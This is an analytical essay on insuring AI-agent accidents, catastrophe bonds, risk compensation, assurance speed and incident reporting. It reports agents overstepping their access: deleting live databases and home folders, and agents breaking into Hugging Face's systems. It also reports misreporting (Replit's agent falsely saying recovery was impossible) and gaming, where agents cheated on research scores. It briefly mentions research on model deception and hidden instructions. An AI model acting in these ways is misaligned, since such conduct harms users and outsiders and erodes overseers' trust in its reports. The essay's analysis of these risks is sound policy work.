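| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than agreed | Insurer and customer set a target accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs, regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | For medium-sized and large firms that deploy it |
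| AXA XL (addition to a cyber policy) | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for firms with their own models, not users of services such as ChatGPT |

AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage, several times the reported settlement for the pedestrian a Cruise car dragged but about a ninth of what Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes. That limit would have been more than enough for most of the agent accidents of 2025 and 2026.

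What triggers a payout matters as much as the limit on it. Under a performance policy, a firm and its insurer might agree on a 2 per cent error rate for a program that reads invoices. If the program gets 5 per cent of 100,000 invoices wrong and each error costs $40 to fix, the insurer pays $120,000 for the 3,000 extra errors, and nobody has to prove fault. But an agent that completes 10,000 tasks and deletes a live database on the next has an error rate of about 0.01 per cent, which is well below that threshold, so its owner would need a different policy to cover the loss.

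Demand for AI insurance seems strong. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 per cent wanted cover tailored to AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Survey answers may overstate what firms would actually buy, however, and Tufts Now points out that many of the new policies cover risks that older ones may already include. A firm can avoid insuring the same loss twice by first checking whether its existing policies exclude it.

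Suppliers' contracts give firms another reason to want insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A firm that pays $60,000 a year and suffers a $2 million loss could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI, unless an exception applies, such as the one for intellectual property claims. The firm, its insurer or the people it harmed would bear the rest of the loss.

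### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and those vary enormously in size. CSIS lists losses from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That range exaggerates the problem because it mixes an accident with a dispute over how a company obtained its training data, two risks that insurers would price separately.

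The product also changes during the policy. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, and the customer may also have given it more access.

Insurers often don't know how their customers use AI, as underwriters admitted in a Lloyd's Market Association survey. Firms with the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy cover, the same adverse selection that hurt Zillow. Asking customers more questions helps only if they know the answers, which PocketOS's founder did not.

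### One fault, many claims

The main fear limiting the supply of cover is that one supplier's fault will harm thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Adding customers who depend on the same supplier does not spread this risk, as with the hundred firms that share a model. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of business use of large general-purpose models.

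Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in one of these models could cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time. Such a flaw lacks the path and end date that help an insurer limit how much hurricane risk it covers in any one place.

Analysts at Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, argued in 2025 that AI alone does not create the usual "single point of failure", meaning a shared technology whose breakdown disrupts many companies. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, the modelling firms CyberCube and Cyence agreed, saying that too few companies depended on AI, or too little of their revenue did. The Guy Carpenter analysts instead expected AI to make ordinary cyberattacks more frequent and severe, but accepted that some losses could accumulate, for instance if ChatGPT went down or many firms downloaded a model with the same bug.

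Guy Carpenter's analysts and Gallagher Re are partly discussing different events. The analysts considered a service that stops, while Gallagher Re considered a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Microsoft's e-mail outage supports the analysts' view of stoppages, since most firms kept trading. But users notice an outage within minutes, whereas they could rely on a slightly wrong model for months, as Zillow and the Dutch tax authority did.

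Guy Carpenter's argument also depends on how much firms rely on AI, and its evidence on this is becoming outdated. Trout and colleagues say that business spending on the most advanced AI grew more than 300 per cent in 2025. Gallagher Re's argument does not account for differences in the instructions, permissions and checks that firms give the same model. Because of these differences, one flaw need not harm them all. For example, most of the users whose files were deleted by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had switched off its protections. No model failure has yet produced thousands of large claims. Insurers are right to limit their exposure to any one AI supplier, but the evidence does not justify refusing to cover AI risk altogether.

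Trout and colleagues recommend a targeted exclusion for losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. This would protect the insurer from the shared risk, but the customer would have no cover for the part of the risk it cannot control, and could recover from the supplier under its contract little more than the fees it had paid. The exclusion would also be hard to apply when the model was only one of several causes, as in the PocketOS deletion. Without detailed logs, the parties could argue for years over which cause counted.

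Insurers and policyholders could also argue over how many accidents there were. Say a firm's AI gives the same bad advice to 1,000 clients, who lose $50,000 each. The firm's policy has a $100,000 retention and a $25 million limit for each event. If every client is a separate event, each loss is below the retention and the insurer pays nothing. If the bad advice is one event, the total loss is $50 million and the insurer pays $25 million.

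### Does insurance make firms safer?

Insurers sometimes reduce accidents as well as pay for them. American fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and car insurers fund the IIHS, whose crash ratings have influenced vehicle design. An AI insurer could charge careful firms less, refuse to cover an agent that can delete backups, or check the permissions a customer gives its agents before renewing the policy.

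But insurance also creates moral hazard, because firms have less incentive to take care once somebody else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) compares this effect with insurers' efforts to improve safety. Insurance makes firms safer only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. The right comparison is with uninsured firms, which still face lawsuits and lost customers.

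Suppose a $30,000 backup system would cut a firm's expected yearly loss from $100,000 to $20,000. The firm would buy it without insurance, but with full insurance at a fixed premium, it has no financial reason to. If the insurer then offers an $80,000 discount for having backups, the firm would buy the system, but the discount only restores the incentive that the insurance removed. Insurance improves on the uninsured outcome only if it corrects a mistake the firm would otherwise have made.

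#### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A firm with few assets tends to spend too little on safety, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Suppose a start-up has $1 million and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. Society's expected loss is $200,000 a year, but the firm's is only $10,000. A safeguard that cost $50,000 a year and halved the risk would cut society's expected loss by $100,000 but the firm's by only $5,000, so the firm would not buy it.

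If the law required the start-up to insure the full $20 million, installing the safeguard would cut a premium equal to expected claims from $200,000 to $100,000. The start-up would then install the safeguard, and insurance would compensate victims if the accident still happened. Without that requirement, the start-up would be unlikely to pay $200,000 a year to protect $1 million. The firms where insurance could help most are therefore the least likely to buy enough voluntarily.

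This argument applies more to small firms that deploy agents than to the largest AI developers, which can pay for most mid-sized accidents themselves. However, the premium could put a useful start-up out of business.

#### Competition

A firm competing for customers may neglect safety research because it would pay the whole cost while rivals could copy the results. An insurer that covers all the competing firms can gain from research that none of them would fund alone. But insurers also compete, and one that demands inspections may lose customers to one that requires only a signature.

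Cyber insurance has a discouraging record. CSIS cites the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for the leading AI developers, preferably one they own jointly, with compulsory cover for catastrophes. This would stop insurers from competing for customers by being lenient, but it would also remove the pressure to keep premiums low.

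#### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophes that harm outsiders, and expects it to help less with small risks and with accidents that harm a product's own customers, who can leave. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour deletion delay after one customer posted an angry complaint, with no insurer involved. By Trout's reasoning, insurance should do relatively little to prevent mid-sized accidents, though customers can't punish a company for risks they don't know about.

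Outsiders have less influence. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and CSIS reports that OpenAI has not agreed. Liability insurance would help in such a case only if the law made OpenAI liable, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm that its customer will not have to pay for.

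CSIS describes the new exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal" that could slow the use of AI without making it safer. A slowdown is plausible, but the claim about safety holds mainly for firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause. A solvent firm that loses its cover must bear any liability in full, so it has more reason to check its AI agents than it did when its policy covered AI losses without mentioning them.

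### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes covering losses too large for ordinary insurers with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that amount. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent safety index, so safer developers would pay less.

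The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top for the uncertainty:

*coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The 2 per cent is a guess because there is no record of AI catastrophes.

Such a bond would be a poor way to cover a single mid-sized loss. On these figures, developers would pay five to seven times the expected damage. That may be worthwhile for protection against ruin, but not for a $10 million settlement that a large company can pay from its own funds. The bond would also normally pay out only after a much larger loss.

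A bond could still help with many medium-sized losses that happen at once. An insurer with 5,000 customers might owe each of them $50,000 after one faulty model update, or $250 million in all. It could sponsor a bond that paid out once industry-wide AI losses passed a set level, one of the triggers discussed in AI Frontiers. This would avoid disputes over the cause of each claim, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful, because the payout would depend on everyone's losses. It would also require a trusted total of AI losses, which nobody yet compiles.

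## Would faster safety assurance reduce the losses?

Safety assurance can prevent accidents, whereas insurance spreads their cost. Assurance consists of the testing, verification, monitoring and incident investigation that give people reason to trust a system in a given use. Doing more of it sooner would almost certainly make each use of AI safer. The effect on total losses is less certain, because people use a safer system more and trust it with more valuable things.

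### The case for speeding it up

Engineers knew how to prevent many of the recent accidents long before they happened. A second person could have checked Knight Capital's servers, and Railway could have stored PocketOS's backups outside the volume they backed up. Neither precaution required research. For failures like these, faster assurance mostly means adding known safeguards to new products sooner.

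Knowledge about newer failures spreads slowly, partly because a company that publishes it may help its rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence concerned the speed of research rather than a safety fix, but the facts outsiders need to judge a risk are often facts that competitors want.

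Testers also have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of an OpenAI model for biological misuse. The testers got access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The testers found that an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused a type of request it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request.

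Eighteen days was long enough to find a failure that appeared on most attempts, but rare failures take far more testing. If *n* runs produce no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that an agent deletes the wrong database less than once in 100,000 runs therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At $5 a run, that would cost $1.5 million, and the next update to the agent could make the result obsolete.

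Comparing AI with people is expensive too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new test tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Timing two specialists on every task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million.

### When total losses rise anyway

Expected yearly loss is use multiplied by the failure rate and the loss per failure. Better assurance lowers the failure rate, but the other two terms may respond. If assurance multiplies the failure rate by *r*, and people then multiply their use by *u* and the loss per failure by *s*, the result is:

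*new total ÷ old total = u × r × s*

Total losses fall only if *u × s* is less than 1 ÷ *r*. If the failure rate halves and the loss per failure stays the same, total losses fall as long as use less than doubles. For small changes, suppose that when the failure rate falls by 1 per cent, use grows by ε per cent and the loss per failure grows by σ per cent. Total losses then change by about ε + σ − 1 per cent, so they fall if ε + σ is below 1.

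In this invented example, the failure rate halves and use triples:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent runs per year | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures per year | 10 | 15 |
| Total loss, at $50,000 per failure | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Value of the work, at $20 per run | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **$1,500,000** | **$5,250,000** |

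Losses rise by 50 per cent, but the net benefit more than triples. The extra runs would probably be worth less than the first ones, because firms automate their most valuable tasks first. But each extra run has an expected loss of $2.50, so any run worth more than that still adds to the net benefit.

The result can change if somebody else bears the losses. Suppose the extra runs are worth only $1 each to the firm, which makes them anyway because the accidents cost it nothing. The 200,000 extra runs bring in $200,000 and cause $500,000 of losses. Better assurance saves $250,000 on the original runs, but the net benefit still falls from $1.5 million to $1.45 million. In this model, better assurance can leave society worse off only if users ignore part of the harm, either because it falls on others or because they trust the system too much. This is a better reason to make firms pay for the damage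 their agents cause than to hold back assurance.

Firms also adopt AI because it becomes cheaper and more capable, so better safety does not explain all growth in use. If use would have doubled without any improvement in assurance, losses would have reached $1 million at the old failure rate. In that case, assurance reduced them by a quarter, to $750,000, even though yearly losses still rose by half.

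### Risk compensation on the road

Economists have argued for fifty years about whether safer cars make people drive less carefully. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) examined the safety equipment that American law began to require in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without it. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a projection from earlier trends and found that the rules had not reduced them. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, although his comparison between states did not show this. In the model's terms, ε + σ was about 1.

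The finding depends heavily on the projection, because nobody could observe the same roads without the rules. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) later looked for more direct evidence in *Improved Safety Through Technical Measures?*, which compared Munich taxis with and without antilock brakes. Drivers with antilock brakes drove less cautiously and had about as many accidents as the others.

By contrast, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. Their paper, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used records of belt use across the United States.

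Drivers may compensate more for better brakes than for seat belts because they can feel better brakes on every trip and use them to drive faster, whereas a belt makes a difference only in a crash. If the same is true of AI, people will compensate more for an agent that visibly makes fewer mistakes than for a backup in another building. For example, if an agent gets one case in 100 wrong and clerks catch 90 per cent of its errors, one error per 1,000 cases gets through. If the agent improves to one error per 1,000 cases and the clerks stop checking, just as many errors get through.

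The studies of driving mostly concern how carefully people drive. Few people triple their mileage because their car has become safer, but firms can triple their use of an AI agent within months. Growth in use therefore matters more for AI than it did for cars, though much of that growth would happen even if safety didn't change.

### When slower adoption is worthwhile

Slowing deployment would also give assurance time to catch up. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out when this would be worthwhile. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back.

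A sector should adopt the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

*extra output now > μ × λ × η × long-run loss if stuck*

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with μ at 20 per cent, λ at 5 per cent and η at one half. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, which falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and 3 per cent after 40. Waiting is therefore useful because it gives society time to learn before it commits more sectors.

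In the illustration, a disaster causes yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Applying the paper's condition for switching to a sector with damages of twice its output gives a switch after about 29 years with the smaller growth gain and 37 years with the larger one.

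A better technology should spread more slowly, although this seems odd, because the damage grows with the technology's power. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of it.

Firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the harm. In the slower-growth case, if the damages to society are twice a firm's output but the firm expects to bear only 1.4 times its output, it would adopt after about 23 or 24 years instead of 29. A tax that varied by sector could correct this. A simpler remedy is what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may adopt freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date.

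These long delays do not apply to ordinary accidents, because the main result assumes damages larger than everything the sector produces with the new technology. When damages are smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find instead that faster growth should speed up adoption. Gradual adoption still makes sense then, but only to avoid temporary costs. The damage from a deleted booking database or a day of stalled robotaxis is tiny compared with the sector's output, so the result for small damages applies.

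The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. That may be reasonable for misuse that experts can foresee, but much less so for agent accidents. Railway, for example, extended its deletion delay only after a customer's agent had deleted a live database. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn safe uses, which would favour trying a technology in a few sectors first.

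Slowing deployment gives up benefits along with losses. In the earlier example, a firm that stayed at 100,000 runs with the old failure rate would lose $250,000 less to accidents each year but forgo $3.75 million of net benefit. Delay is worthwhile when a mistake would be hard to reverse and testing could reveal it in the meantime. It may also need some means of enforcement. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter concerns frontier AI research, though, and a firm can delay letting an agent handle its invoices without a treaty.

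### Can AI speed up its own assurance?

AI agents can already do some safety research quickly and cheaply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents ten problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, made-up claims, and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model was processing. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it down before seeing any result, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. It then received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

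The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance on several tests. It was a geometric mean, so a method that closed the whole gap on one test and none on another scored zero. On all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Larger models improved too, and the models kept most of the general abilities the researchers checked.

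Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods and the people could not, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a firm can afford many failed attempts by agents.

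An early test on a much stronger model was also encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on this data, the unfinished version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full training.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Their work covers only failures that a test can measure. Deleting the wrong files should be one of these, because a tester can give an agent a simulated server and count the files it wrongly deletes.

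Choosing what to study is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

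With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test cannot reliably rank the models. The results do suggest that a model can be very good at general tasks without being a good judge of safety proposals. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people, and the best model already reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

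Weak judgement matters because nobody may notice the mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain errors that both people and agents miss. Developers would then release a system believing it to be safer than it is. In the loss model, this false confidence would raise use and the amount at stake without lowering the failure rate. The argument applies most strongly to questions such as whether a model has hidden aims, and much less to whether an agent leaves a test server intact.

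Meanwhile, AI is quickly becoming more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks, which would make it ten times as long after a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

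METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task close to assurance. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models came close to the required standard, whereas all had fallen clearly short a year earlier.

The trend in task length is an imperfect guide to accidents because it does not distinguish between a model that fails half the time harmlessly and one that fails as often but deletes databases. Firms may also hand over work more slowly than the trend implies. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam that, at an 80 per cent success rate, agents handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Capability is probably outpacing assurance on work that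 needs judgement, but assurance could improve nearly as fast as capability for failures that a computer can count.

### What aviation achieved, and how long it took

Commercial flying shows that safety can improve faster than use grows. According to *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024), a passenger's risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, a reduction by a factor of about 39. Airlines carried roughly 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019, about 14 times as many. With these rough figures (*u* = 14 and *r* = 1/39), the loss model gives a fall of more than 60 per cent in expected deaths.

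Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the improvement in air safety, but accident investigators often showed which changes to make. The system for investigating crashes took decades to build. Congress made the Commerce Department responsible for investigations in 1926. Rules requiring flight recorders on large, high-flying American airliners took effect in 1958, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which now investigates crashes, began work in 1967.

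A national system for reporting near misses came later still, after an accident that such a system might have prevented. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

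Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA. NASA removes their names and cannot punish anyone, and the US aviation regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. AI developers have no close equivalent. Other firms learned about the PocketOS incident because its founder's angry post drew millions of views, which is not a reliable way to share safety lessons.

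Reports help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that existing data showed more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there between October 2021 and December 2024. The regulator had this warning before the collision, much as Knight Capital had its 97 e-mails.

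*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies probably cannot learn from accidents as aviation did. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

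That is a strong objection for failures caused by the model itself. It is weaker for most of the agent accidents of 2025 and 2026, because investigators did not need to understand the model to see that a token had too many permissions or that the backups were in the wrong place. Those lessons should also remain useful when the model is replaced, whereas a lesson about one model's behavior may be obsolete within months. A fix to an airliner keeps its value longer because the design stays in service for decades.

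### Reporting duties and the EU's delay

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to authorities. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone dies and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who can receive public benefits, so the rules could cover a successor to the Dutch risk model.

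Most of these rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, July 2026). The duty to report incidents depends on a system being high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before then.

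The first group of rules was due to apply in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If METR's trend continues, the length of software tasks that AI can complete will grow about twentyfold over that period. The delay gives firms time to prepare, and hurried compliance can be as careless as hurried patching. But regulators could have collected incident reports during the delay without enforcing every other requirement, and they will now start with less evidence than they could have had.

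Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, set a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents involving frontier models, but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A coding agent that deletes a rental firm's bookings would normally fall outside both that definition and the EU's list of high-risk uses. Reporting laws are therefore most likely to miss accidents that cause mid-sized financial losses.

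A useful reporting duty could cover only agents that delete live data, make unauthorised payments or enter outside systems. Reports could include the number of runs as well as the loss. Aviation's experience suggests protecting people who report honest mistakes, while keeping penalties for those who conceal them.

### Better models or tighter limits?

Some failures should become rarer as models improve. Others depend mainly on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions.

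| Failure | Would a better model help? | What limits the loss anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deleted home folders by mistake | Yes | Confining the agent to a working folder |
| Replit's agent said recovery was impossible | Yes | Backups that people regularly test |
| PocketOS's agent used a token with full control | Partly, if it asked first | Tokens that cannot delete, and separate backups |
| Pricing programs learned to keep prices high | Probably not | Tests by competition authorities |
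| One faulty update reached every customer | Only if it prevented the flaw | Staged release and a second supplier |

The PocketOS agent guessed that its command would affect only the test system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer model as better at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and as waiting for the user before consequential decisions. This behaviour would have prevented several of the deletions, but a model can wait only if it recognises that a decision is consequential, and the PocketOS agent did not. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion whether or not the agent recognised the risk.

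If backups cut the loss per failure from $50,000 to $2,000, the 300,000 runs in the earlier example would cause only $60,000 of losses a year at the old failure rate of one in 10,000, compared with $750,000 from halving the failure rate alone. Use would have to grow 25-fold to cancel the saving. Firms may respond to good backups by giving agents more freedom, much as the Munich drivers took more risks when they had better brakes, but the damage from each deletion stays small as long as the backups work.

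Backups can't undo a mistaken payment, a false tip to the police or the leak of a medical record. To prevent such mistakes, a firm has to restrict what the agent may do or have a person approve the action, and both reduce the time the agent saves. The cheapest arrangement is usually to let agents work freely where people can undo mistakes, and to require approval only for the few actions they can't reverse.

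Staged release limits the damage from flaws that many customers share. If an update makes one session in 1,000 fail in a service with 10 million sessions a day, releasing it to everyone causes 10,000 failures on the first day. Releasing it to 1 per cent of sessions causes about 100, which is enough for the supplier to notice and stop the release.

A rarer flaw, affecting one session in 10 million, would have only a 1 per cent chance of showing up in a day of the first stage. Some flaws also appear only under particular conditions. Microsoft's faulty e-mail update ran worldwide for more than three months before high traffic and reduced capacity exposed it, so a week-long first stage would probably not have revealed the fault.
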